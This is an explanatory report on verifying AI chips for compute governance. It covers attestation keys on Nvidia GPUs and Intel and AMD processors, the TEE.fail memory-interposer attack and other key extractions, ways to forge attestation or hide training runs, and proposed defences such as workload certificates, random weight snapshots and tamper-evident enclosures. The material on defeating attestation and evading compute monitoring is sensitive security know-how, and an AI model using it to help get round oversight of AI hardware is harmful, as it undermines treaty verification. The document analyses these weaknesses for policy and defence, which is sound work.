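Shen and Qin's attack combined two weaknesses. AMD had acknowledged one of them in a 2021 security bulletin, without technical details, and published another notice in May 2026 after the pair showed that the flaw was exploitable. The repairs Shen and Qin propose mostly change the start-up code or the circuits that store the seed, so they would protect future processors. A cautious verifier might have to reject all reports from Milan processors, including those of honest owners.

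### The two keys behind GPU attestation

An Nvidia GPU running as a secure enclave, which Nvidia calls confidential computing mode, relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. That processor must support either AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs how a verifier checks an H100 in this mode. The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key, which it derives at startup from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. A separate device key, which Nvidia calls the Device Identity Key, signs a certificate for the attestation key. Only one of the GPU's internal processors can read the Device Identity Key.

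The verification software runs inside the protected virtual machine. It checks the certificates and measurements, and queries an Nvidia online service to find out whether any of the certificates are no longer valid.

The main processor provides the evidence that the software using the GPU is inside a protected virtual machine, in a report it signs with a key that Intel or AMD has certified. The GPU's own report does not show this, even when it is valid. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too, because the virtual machine holds the data and controls the GPU's settings.

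A remote party therefore has to trust two keys from two companies. Intel (2026) describes a service, built with Nvidia, that checks both reports in one process. Using one process is more convenient, but a forged processor report would still make half of the combined evidence false.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security firm showed in *TEE.fail* that a processor's protections can be defeated with equipment costing under $1,000. They attached a device called an interposer between a server's processor and one of its memory modules to record the encrypted data passing between them. They built it from second-hand parts with simple soldering tools. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system.

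Intel and AMD encrypt this memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer cannot read the data directly but can tell when a value repeats. In TEE.fail, those repetitions revealed enough about a signing operation to recover the key Intel's software was using.

The Intel machines had every available security update and held Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". A verifier would have had no reason to reject them. The team obtained some keys but not others:

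| Key | Obtained? |
|---|---|
| Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which vouches for a processor's attestation keys | Yes, from fully updated machines |
| Private key of a node in Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX | Yes, and it gave access to the network's master key |
| Signing keys of a program inside an AMD protected virtual machine | Yes |
| AMD's own attestation key | No |
| Nvidia GPU's Device Identity Key or attestation key | No |

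With the Intel key, the team could certify attestation keys it had made and sign false reports about any software. AMD's attestation key was less exposed because, unlike Intel's, it is not held in main memory. The attack extracted keys from both companies' enclaves, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs* reports, but the AMD keys belonged to a program running in the enclave, not to the processor.

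The researchers defeated GPU attestation without a GPU key by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer alongside forged Intel evidence. Two applications, one for running programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, accepted this evidence even though their workloads were running without enclave protection.

IAPS proposes a location check that accepts only replies signed by the GPU's own key. This check would have withstood the TEE.fail attack because that key never left the GPU. A record of what the GPU was computing is more vulnerable because evidence about the customer's program comes from the main processor.

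TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. Two attacks announced the previous month, WireTap and Battering RAM, had used similar devices on servers with older DDR4 memory. Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly all server enclaves on sale. Each extraction yields only one processor's key, but whoever holds that key can sign false reports on other machines.

### Breaks within reach of academic teams

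The table lists the access and money each of the main key-extraction attacks required. "Academic resources" means equipment and skills available to a university research group.

| Attack | Access | Published cost or time | Academic resources enough? | Can existing devices be repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnovsky, 2010 | Opened chip | Months of work | Uncertain: a specialist with a private laboratory | No |
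| ROCA, 2017 | Public key only | Up to $40,000 per 2,048-bit key | Yes | Mostly, with new firmware and keys |
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Software | Ordinary computer | Yes | Yes, with updates and new keys |
| TPM-Fail, 2019 | Software or network | 4 minutes to 5 hours | Yes | Intel's yes; STMicroelectronics made a new version |
| faulTPM, 2023 | Opened computer | About $200; 2–3 hours | Yes | Not fully |
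| TEE.fail, 2025 | Opened server | Under $1,000 | Yes | No |
| Shen and Qin, 2026 | Full software control of server | No special equipment | Yes | Probably not fully |

University groups carried out every attack here except Tarnovsky's. Cost would hardly have deterred anyone, since even the older $170,000 estimate for recording memory traffic is less than the price of six H100s at $30,000 each. The skill needed to discover an attack is a bigger obstacle, but it counts towards the fixed cost *F* because later attackers need less expertise once a team has published a method.

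Attacks can also take little time per machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, puts the time TEE.fail needed at about 15 minutes. An owner of 10,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, would have 1,250 servers. At that rate, one person would need about 313 hours, or eight working weeks, to take a key from every main processor board. This would be a minor delay for an owner planning a training run of several months. No comparable figure exists for the GPUs' own keys.

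### Why manufacturers exclude physical attacks

Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice released with the research, that the new attack did not change its view that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations.

This exclusion makes sense for cloud customers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the customer distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the server's software but trusts it not to attack the hardware. Rezabek (2026) also assumes that the cloud provider can be trusted with physical integrity.

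That trust has some basis, because large cloud companies employ guards, control access to their buildings and would lose customers if a physical attack came to light. An employee would have to bring in equipment, install it on a running server and remove it, all without being noticed, and might need help from colleagues who could report the attack. Protecting a server's memory from such an employee would also make the server slower or more expensive for everyone.

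In compute governance, the cloud company may be the suspect. A firm in Johor accused of diverting chips already has physical access to its own hardware, and a state can order its engineers to keep quiet. The owner can also repeat a failed attack as often as necessary. The manufacturers have excluded the adversary that a regulator or treaty partner worries about. Their guarantee holds only if the owner complies, so it cannot be used as evidence of compliance.

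In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the exclusion of physical attacks, arguing that physical access is precisely what enclaves are supposed to protect against. This overstates the problem for cloud customers, who still gain protection from remote attackers, but it is a fair description of what compute governance would need.

Nvidia's stated aims went further than those of the processor makers. Two months before TEE.fail, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) listed "basic physical attacks" as in scope and only "sophisticated" ones as out of scope. One goal was to prevent interposers on memory and on the link between processor and GPU from leaking data or code. Nvidia encrypts that link itself but relies on Intel or AMD to protect the server's main memory, and neither company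 claimed to protect it against interposers.

AMD has slightly narrowed its exclusion. Asad and colleagues report that current firmware checks at start-up for memory modules that misrepresent their size, the method used in the 2024 BadRAM attack. The result appears in the attestation report. This check would not detect a passive recording device like the one in TEE.fail, which does not misrepresent anything.

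Before 2025, some blockchain networks had the same problem as compute governance. They let strangers join with their own servers as long as those servers passed attestation, so every owner was a possible attacker. In the Ethereum forum post, an employee of a company building such a network found that every network that published a response either already restricted who could run a server or introduced restrictions. These networks had money at stake and strong commercial reasons to stay open, so their restrictions are good evidence that attestation alone is inadequate when the owner is untrusted.

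### Endorsement by a trusted organisation

One defence against attacks that require physical access to a server is to check who controls it. In Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* scheme, a data centre's operator reads each main processor's unique identity number from evidence that the manufacturer has certified, then signs a certificate confirming that the processor is one of its own.

A verifier first performs ordinary attestation, then compares the identity number in the processor's report with the one in the organisation's certificate. If an attacker steals a key from a processor at home and forges a report, the check fails because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the home processor, whose number is not on the organisation's list. In tests, the comparison added about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can withdraw a certificate itself when it sells a server or suspects tampering.

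Other schemes differ mainly in who provides the endorsement:

- AMD can issue special signing keys to registered cloud companies, but only for SEV-SNP.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a server's owner sign for it, but only for SGX and TDX.
- Proof of Cloud, run by an alliance of organisations, uses measures such as human witnesses to confirm where processors are, and requires a majority vote to add one.

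*TEE Anchor* works with main processors from several manufacturers and needs no central registry, but it does not cover GPUs. Nvidia's device certificates might allow a similar list of GPUs, though the verifier would also need evidence that a particular GPU was attached to a particular endorsed server.

All these schemes assume that the endorser is honest, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. An American regulator might accept Microsoft's endorsement of servers in its Malaysian data centre, since Microsoft has a lot to lose from lying. An endorsement from Company-1, the firm in the Super Micro case, would have been worthless, because prosecutors say its executives took part in the diversion. China would have just as little reason to trust an American company's endorsement of American data centres.

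An international inspectorate could sign the certificates after examining the servers. To keep its endorsement credible after the visit, the inspectors would have to return or rely on sealed enclosures that show whether anyone has opened the servers since.

Chuang and colleagues report that users responded to TEE.fail by trying to verify that servers are in secure cloud data centres. For compute governance, this defence could be circular, because proposals use attestation to establish a chip's location. If the same key supports both the attestation and the evidence of location, someone who steals it can forge both. The evidence of location has to come from another source, such as an inspector's visit or a signal delay measured with a different key.

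### Revoking stolen keys

A manufacturer or regulator can revoke a stolen key's certificate by adding it to a list that verifiers consult. When only one device has been broken, this takes little effort and affects no other devices. It requires identifying the device the key came from. The anonymous signatures in early SGX prevented this, but current Intel and AMD certificates identify the processor.

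A verifier can revoke a stolen key only after learning of the theft, and copying a key need not change the original chip's behaviour. The same chip identity appearing in two places at once can indicate a copied key, but the absence of duplicates does not prove that no key has been copied. If a verifier has a 5% chance each month of detecting that a particular key is stolen, the key would stay in use for an average of 20 months, long enough to complete a large training run. At a 50% chance, the average would fall to two months. Random inspections might therefore improve revocation more than a faster revocation list would.

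Sakurai notes that revocation by the manufacturer can be slow, because someone must first report the compromise and the manufacturer must then act. An organisation that keeps its own revocation list can act sooner. But if the owner of the servers is the suspect, the verifier should control the list.

Revocation is much more disruptive when the weakness affects a whole product line. If a regulator revoked every key that an attacker might have extracted with TEE.fail, most current server enclaves would fail verification, including those of honest owners. New keys would not help much, because the same attack could extract them. After Foreshadow, Intel could issue new keys to machines that had installed an update, but TEE.fail extracted keys from machines that were fully updated.

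Control over revocation could also become a political problem. Nvidia's service currently determines whether a GPU's certificate is still valid. A rival government might fear that Washington would pressure Nvidia to declare its compliant chips invalid during a dispute. The GPUs would keep working, but they could no longer prove their identity. A treaty could avoid this by requiring both sides to approve each revocation, but a cheating state could then delay the revocation of its own keys.

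### Stronger memory encryption

The most direct fix for TEE.fail would be memory encryption that produces different encrypted text each time the processor writes the same data, so that an observer could no longer recognise repeated values. Intel used this kind of encryption in earlier versions of SGX for personal computers, which protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. Server enclaves needed up to a terabyte, and Intel dropped the stronger encryption to reach that size.

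Encrypting each write differently requires extra data, such as a counter for every block of memory, which the processor has to store, protect and fetch when it reads the block. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on making this practical for large memories. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Intel told the researchers that an update cannot change how its memory encryption works, so existing servers cannot be fixed that way. AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from other software on the server, but not from a device attached to the memory connection. A server bought in 2026 could remain vulnerable to this type of attack until its owner retires it.

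GPUs have a partial advantage here. An H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor, so there is no removable module for an attacker to attach an interposer to. Data in that memory is unencrypted while the GPU works on it, so its security depends on how hard it is to get inside the package. Gu and colleagues say that Nvidia's threat model excludes opening the package to probe its connections. They expect such attacks to be difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

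A state could afford to destroy some chips while learning to extract a key. Ruining 100 H100s, for example, would cost $3 million at $30,000 each. It is unclear whether its engineers would succeed, and whether their method would then work reliably on thousands more chips.

### What the public record leaves out

Universities publish attacks, while intelligence agencies generally keep theirs secret so that they keep working. The published cost of breaking a device is therefore an upper limit, because someone may already have done it more cheaply or skillfully. The lack of a published break does not show that a device is secure. TEE.fail lowered the published cost of recording memory traffic by more than 99%. The older figure had encouraged people to think that only rich attackers could do it.

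The keys in AI chips have had far less public scrutiny than Intel's and AMD's. An H100 is expensive to experiment on, and Nvidia has published few details of its security design. Gu and colleagues studied the H100 by watching how Nvidia's software communicated with it and comparing the results with patents. They found some unencrypted information about commands passing between the processor and the GPU. When they read more than four million locations in the GPU's control area with protection switched on, 1,042 still returned non-zero values, and they could not determine what all of them revealed. They did not expose a device key, but they also did not try to extract one by physically attacking the chip.

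A government might also obtain keys without breaking a chip. Sakurai states that an enclave's manufacturer knows either its attestation key or the secret from which that key is derived. The Ethereum forum post speculates that American authorities could make Intel or AMD disclose such secrets through national security letters, which are demands for records with a gagging order. These letters are probably the wrong legal tool, since they mainly cover customer and transaction records. No public evidence shows that any government has obtained enclave keys in this way. A Chinese verifier checking American data centres would still have to consider the possibility, because a report forged with the manufacturer's secret would look genuine.

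The hardware fingerprints proposed as a substitute for stored keys have been tested even less against owners trying to fake them. Governments could reduce the uncertainty about Nvidia's device keys by paying independent laboratories to attack a few dozen GPUs and publishing the cost of any successful attack, while withholding the method until Nvidia had responded. Regulators now have to guess the *c* in *F* + *cN*, and these tests would give them a figure.

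## Attesting what a chip was used for

A regulator could know exactly where 10,000 H100s are and trust every signature they produce, yet not know what they are computing. Usage attestation, a signed record of the computation a chip performed, is meant to supply that information. Usage is harder to prove than location because a location check can rely on the speed of light, whereas no physical law limits what an owner can claim about a computation.

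Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Chips do the same arithmetic for inference, when a finished model answers questions, and for many scientific simulations. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that a beneficial model and a criminal one need the same hardware to train, and differ at most in their code and data. Finished work leaves no physical trace on the chip. The next job overwrites the memory, and an H100 that spent a year training a banned model looks the same as one that spent it forecasting the weather. The evidence has to come from a record made during the computation, on equipment that the owner controls.

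Software can often tell from a cluster's power use and network traffic when it is training a model. Ansari cites classifiers that did this with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, on systems whose users were not trying to hide anything. But most rules would permit most training, so to tell whether a particular run broke a rule, the verifier needs to know which model it produced, from what data and with how much computation.

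### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues describe how chips could produce such records, which they call hardware-backed workload certificates. Suppose a treaty requires developers to run a safety test on any very large model before releasing it. A developer's cluster would go through four steps:

1. **Declaration.** When loading a job, the developer states in a fixed format whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the model's weights and data will be. The code needs no separate declaration, because the developer has to load it anyway.
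2. **Measured software.** Secure boot ensures that the chips and server processors run only approved firmware and operating systems. This system software compares the job with the declaration while it runs, or logs the data for a later comparison.
3. **Signed record.** The system software signs a certificate that links the result to its origins, for example a set of weights to the program and dataset that produced it.
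4. **Later check.** The verifier checks the signature and tests whether the model, data and code meet the treaty's requirements. The test runs in a secure enclave or on computers that both sides trust, so that the weights stay secret.

Comparing the job with the declaration is the hard part. The system software cannot identify the trained model just from what leaves the cluster, because a developer could disguise the weights as something harmless. It therefore has to follow the data inside the cluster. Training has some recognisable patterns, such as chips repeatedly pooling their updates to the weights, but Baker and colleagues list a reliable check as an open research problem.

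The approved software must also stay in place for the whole job. Manufacturers often let owners disable secure boot, so a chip that passed a check could later run different firmware. Proposed remedies include a firmware update that removes this option, a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs unapproved firmware, and checks at random times. An owner might also build a cluster that mixes certified chips with chips that keep no records. To prevent this, certified chips could require proof that every other chip in the cluster runs the same software.

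Developers have already released a limited open-source version of workload certificates. Any version depends on keeping its signing keys secret. An owner who extracted a server processor's key, as in TEE.fail, could sign false certificates.

Shavit points out that customers also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, and that there is no straightforward way to tell whether a given job is neural-network training. Until there is one, some chips would have to be exempt from keeping records. The guarantee would then apply only to the chips that the owner allowed the verifier to monitor.

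### Work that nobody recorded

A certificate is evidence that a job took place, but the lack of one is not evidence that no job did. A developer who had trained a banned model could withhold that certificate and hand over a thousand genuine ones for permitted work. Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to expose the gap:

- **Secure storage:** The chip counts the certificates it has produced and keeps the count where the owner cannot change it. If the count is 412 and the owner presents 409, three are missing.
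- **Secure memory:** The chip keeps its certificates in memory that loses its contents without power, along with a record of how long it has been running. An owner could erase the certificates by cutting the power, but the restart would show.
- **Compute accounting:** Each certificate includes the chip-hours that the job used, and the verifier compares the total with the hours that the owner's chips were available.
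- **Offline licensing:** The chip regularly shares its certificates and loses some of its functions if no confirmation of receipt arrives in time.

The storage and memory methods rely on the same system software that produces the certificates, so one flaw could defeat both the certificates and the check on them. Compute accounting is more independent, but it covers only chips the verifier knows about. Licensing works even if the owner is uncooperative, but it gives the verifier the power to disable a rival's chips. In one design that Ansari describes, a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement in which a few of the owner's chips issue the licences and the verifier monitors those chips, so that it would see every licence but could not refuse one.

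Sensors outside the chip could provide another check. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector trained only on recordings of permitted work flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson tried to disguise.

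The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. The experiment used a small model on one GPU. The method also needs trustworthy reference recordings, which the verifier would have to make on the owner's hardware.

### Counting operations

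Some rules use the number of operations in a training run as a rough measure of what the model can do. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Consider a limit ten times as high, 10²⁶. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. If it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, reaching the limit takes

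10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. That would keep 10,000 chips busy for 289 days, or 100,000 chips for 29 days.

Chip-hours are fairly easy to count but hard to convert into operations. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilisation, the share of its peak speed that it achieves, ranges from below 1% to about 90%. Over that range, 69 million chip-hours could represent anything from 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU threshold, to 2.25 × 10²⁶, more than twice the limit in this example.

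One solution is to estimate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

The verifier then looks for chip-hours left unaccounted for, and the result is sensitive to the assumed utilisation. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁶ operations and claims that it took 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If its engineers achieved 50%, the run took only 56 million. The remaining chip-hours, about 14 million, would be enough for a hidden run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the EU threshold.

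Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming high utilisation, which leaves less room for hidden work. But an honest developer with inefficient software would then seem to have millions of unexplained chip-hours. Developers could also pad their declarations with work they never did, so the verifier would have to look for duplicate jobs and try to reproduce some intermediate results.

Counting operations on the chip itself would avoid guessing utilisation. H100s already have performance counters that could do this, but they are meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Ansari considers them the cheapest option and the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that current GPUs offer little telemetry a verifier can trust, and proposes estimating activity from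 the timing and memory behaviour of test computations instead.

A more ambitious design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would hold an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and would stop part of the chip when the allowance ran out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or less than 0.5%. The chip has room for them, but no working prototype exists.

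### Which chips worked on which model

Even an accurate count for every chip would not show which chips had worked together. In the 289-day run, each of the 10,000 chips performs 10²² operations. If the same chips instead spent those 289 days training 10,000 unrelated small models, each chip's count would be the same, but only the single large run would reach the limit.

The contents of one chip's memory are not enough to establish what the chip was used for either. A large model does not fit on a single chip, so developers split its weights into pieces called shards. Shavit notes that a verifier who finds one shard cannot tell how many others there are. To identify the other chips in the run, the verifier needs a certificate that lists the whole cluster, records of traffic between chips, or the developer's own account of the run.

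Traffic records are useful because large training runs have usually needed very fast links between chips, but that may change. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Several firms could also contribute chips to a joint run so that each firm's share looks small. Shavit proposes catching such runs by sampling chips from all owners as though they belonged to one, which takes many more inspections.

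A developer could also declare one long training run as several short ones, each continuing from the last. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short number. When a developer legitimately builds on an existing model, the rule would have to add the operations from earlier runs. The count would still leave out some improvements, such as those from letting a finished model use more computation on each answer.

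### Snapshots and re-running

Shavit's proposal requires less of the chip than workload certificates do. The firmware briefly pauses the chip at random moments and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It then computes a hash that in practice only those weights could produce, and saves the hash where the owner cannot change it. Because the timing is random, the owner cannot swap in false weights just before a snapshot.

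The owner must also keep a transcript of each training run, including its settings, the training data in order, and periodic copies of the whole model (checkpoints). Inspectors later choose chips at random, check them for tampering, and read the saved hashes. For each hash, the owner must supply a transcript of the run that produced the hashed weights.

Re-running the whole transcript would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier tests only some segments. It starts from a checkpoint *W*ᵢ, repeats the next *k* training steps with the recorded data and gets a result *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ. The segment passes if this is close enough to the owner's next checkpoint:

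‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε.

The verifier has to allow a small difference, ε, because hardware noise makes even two honest runs diverge. The test would take place on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. The verifier would learn whether the transcript passed without seeing the developer's data.

Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days. Over 30 days, a chip then has a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of taking at least one. If a firm uses 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for a banned run, about 9.5% of its chips will hold evidence after a month. Inspectors who check 24 chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that holds evidence.

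Smaller runs are much harder to catch. Shavit calculates that, with ten million chips worldwide, finding a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 6,000 inspections a year, while finding one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take 2.4 million. The calculation assumes that the run continues to twice the legal limit, since snapshots from before it passed the limit would not show a violation. To catch runs of 10²⁶ operations with this confidence, the verifier would have to set the legal limit at half that number.

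Shavit's proposal depends less on remote attestation than workload certificates do, because it also uses physical inspection. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's security, but expects most such attacks to leave visible damage. Inspection may miss attacks on server processors, however, because researchers have extracted their keys without opening the chip. This weakness could also affect AI chips that lack attestation, since Shavit suggests permanently pairing them with a server processor that has it.

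Fake transcripts are a more basic problem. Researchers have fooled the original re-running test, known as proof-of-learning, and nobody has produced an efficient version that provably rejects all fakes. A state might also spend more on a convincing fake than it spent on the original run. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier also require random starting weights and a random data order, and check that each checkpoint has memorised the data the model had just seen.

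Some reinforcement learning cannot use a random data order, because the model generates its own training data as it learns. This is a serious gap, since leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. However, the owner must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face, which gives the verifier an advantage. Those tests could include secret ones and any that researchers invent before the inspection.

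### Tests on H100 and Blackwell GPUs

Mathematical proofs of training could in principle remove the need to trust the chip, but they are still far too slow. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to verify one training step of VGG11, a small image-recognition network. The paper's own system, also called PAL\*M, instead uses secure enclaves to produce signed evidence that a particular operation, such as training or testing a model, turned certain inputs into certain outputs.

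PAL\*M runs in a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor, connected to an H100 in confidential computing mode. It hashes the inputs and outputs, adds the GPU's attestation, and has the processor sign the result. A verifier can then check, for example, that a model was trained on a particular dataset without seeing the model or the dataset. The evidence can also be chained, so a proof of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can support a later proof that the resulting model gave a certain answer.

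Large datasets complicate this. They often don't fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk, in random order, while the owner could be altering them. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it reads it and multiplies the results together:

MSH = *h*(*b*₁) × *h*(*b*₂) × … × *h*(*b*ₙ),

where each *b* is a record joined to its position in the dataset. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so random sampling does not change the final value. If the owner substitutes another record or moves one to a different position, the value no longer matches.

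The table shows, from the measured running times, how much longer each task took with PAL\*M than in the same enclave without it.

| Task | Added time |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.01–5.9% |
| Fine-tuning three models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) | 0.1–2.1% |
| Running a standard knowledge test | 0.9–12.6% |
| A 50-prompt chat session | 3.9–12.8% |
| Preparing a dataset | 0.4–60% |
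| Answering single prompts | 84–198% |

For training, fine-tuning, testing and data preparation, the low figures are for datasets held in protected memory and the high figures are for datasets read from disk. Hashing a record from disk took about 2.5 milliseconds for every task, which is trivial compared with the time a training step takes, but not compared with the time simple data preparation takes.

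The added training time is small enough for practical use, but the experiment took only about seven hours on one H100. The 10²⁶-operation run would need roughly ten million times as many chip-hours. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of training across many machines to future work. PAL\*M also proves only the operations for which someone requests a proof, so it does not solve the completeness problem.

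PAL\*M's threat model assumes that the attacker controls the host's software but excludes physical attacks, including attaching devices to the memory connection and swapping GPUs. A formal analysis confirmed that the protocol is secure under those assumptions. Like the processor makers' guarantees, PAL\*M therefore offers little evidence about an owner suspected of breaking a treaty.

Confidential computing also slows down any system of this type. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200s by running the same work with protection on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its speed, while unadapted standard software lost 30 to 40%. Training lost 10 to 13% at 16-bit precision. In one test at 8-bit precision, each training step took 24% longer.

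The arithmetic hardly slowed down. Encrypting the data that GPUs exchange caused the training slowdown, so better software cannot remove most of it. A 10 to 13% slowdown across the whole 10,000-chip run would extend it from 289 days to about 318 to 327. A developer racing a rival might object to losing a month, but Shavit's view that a 1% overhead is much easier to accept than 20% suggests that an overhead of 10 to 13% is negotiable.

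The penalty could be larger in a real cluster. A run on 10,000 chips would span many servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They report that confidential computing blocks the usual direct route between a GPU's memory and the network, forcing data to take a slower one. The results are still progress, because in April 2026 Ansari described the lack of support for multiple GPUs as the central limitation of GPU enclaves, and the Blackwell tests show eight GPUs working together.

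### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict one kind of computation on chips it sells. In February 2021 it launched a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that ran at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying gaming cards in bulk, and Nvidia wanted to leave more for gamers and sell miners a separate product. Shavit cites this limit as a precedent for using firmware to enforce rules about how a chip is used.

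Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining did not last long. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on the RTX 3060. The company added the limiter to more models that May, but by August mining software could recover about 70% of the limited cards' full mining speed. By May 2022, about 15 months after the RTX 3060 launched, software could restore all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which removed the reason for the limiter, and Nvidia later dropped it.

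Software developers with a commercial motive, rather than states with laboratories, defeated the limiter. Their task was easier than an AI developer's would be, because they could see at once whether a card had sped up, while someone faking a training transcript might not learn whether the fake had worked until an inspection months later. But Nvidia's task was easier too, since it only had to recognise a particular type of mining. A rule on AI training would have to cover many kinds of model and software, including some that did not exist when the chip was made.

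The accidental driver release illustrates a risk that Shavit identifies for usage records. If a manufacturer has ever signed firmware without the required restrictions, an owner may be able to install it. Chips therefore need to block installation of older versions, and the verifier needs proof of which version was running before the inspection.

### How close the mechanisms are to use

Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. The ratings for those most relevant to a chip's use are:

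| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable |
| Classifying workloads from power and network data | Currently deployable with cooperative owners; near-term against evasion |
| Attesting workloads with secure enclaves | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
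| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |
| Limits on networking built into the chip | Speculative |

Ansari identifies on-chip counting, proof of training and built-in enforcement as the least mature mechanisms and the ones treaties would need most. The two speculative entries are even less developed. The mechanisms that work today mostly depend on a cloud company's cooperation, so they are better suited to domestic regulation than to verifying a rival state's compliance.

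The estimate of 18 months to four years by Aarne, Fist and Withers covers only development. Ansari notes that they allow another four years for the mechanisms to spread to enough chips. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore be ready between mid-2032 and early 2035. Treaty designers also propose other safeguards. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, while four include on-chip verification and four include cryptographic proof of training.

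## Sealed enclosures meant to withstand states

A usage record is weak evidence if the chip's owner can open the machine that produced it. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposal to seal each AI chip in an enclosure that wipes the chip's secrets when anyone breaks in. A small independent computer inside the enclosure would check what the chip does. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), developed the original concept, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out a broader version in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They hope the device could serve as a neutral inspector, which rival governments have trouble finding.

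### Inside the enclosure

The enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a small computer called the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes several ways to detect a break-in. One is to embed a mesh of fine conductors in the walls and keep measuring its electrical properties, which change if someone damages the mesh. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation and abnormal voltages or temperatures. A battery keeps the sensors running when the owner unplugs the chip.

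When the sensors detect tampering, the device wipes its secrets, including the key it uses to sign claims. It can also destroy the AI chip. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the circuits, which might work on existing chips. Blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses would also work, but manufacturers would have to build the fuses into the chip. These mechanisms would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

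Tamper evidence is enough if an agreement only requires proof of past work. A promise about future work needs stronger protection. A state that openly abandons a treaty doesn't care about leaving traces, so the chip has to stop working before the state can remove the controls.

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. Depending on the design, it can read the chip's memory, the instructions sent to it, its traffic with other chips, its performance counters and its power use. Petrie and Aarne favour an "interlock", in which all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through a point that the guarantee processor monitors. The processor could then encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it. This would help identify which chips worked together on a model, which counting operations on each chip does not reveal.

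Encryption takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate the share as

share = bytes per second × operations per byte / the chip's operations per second.

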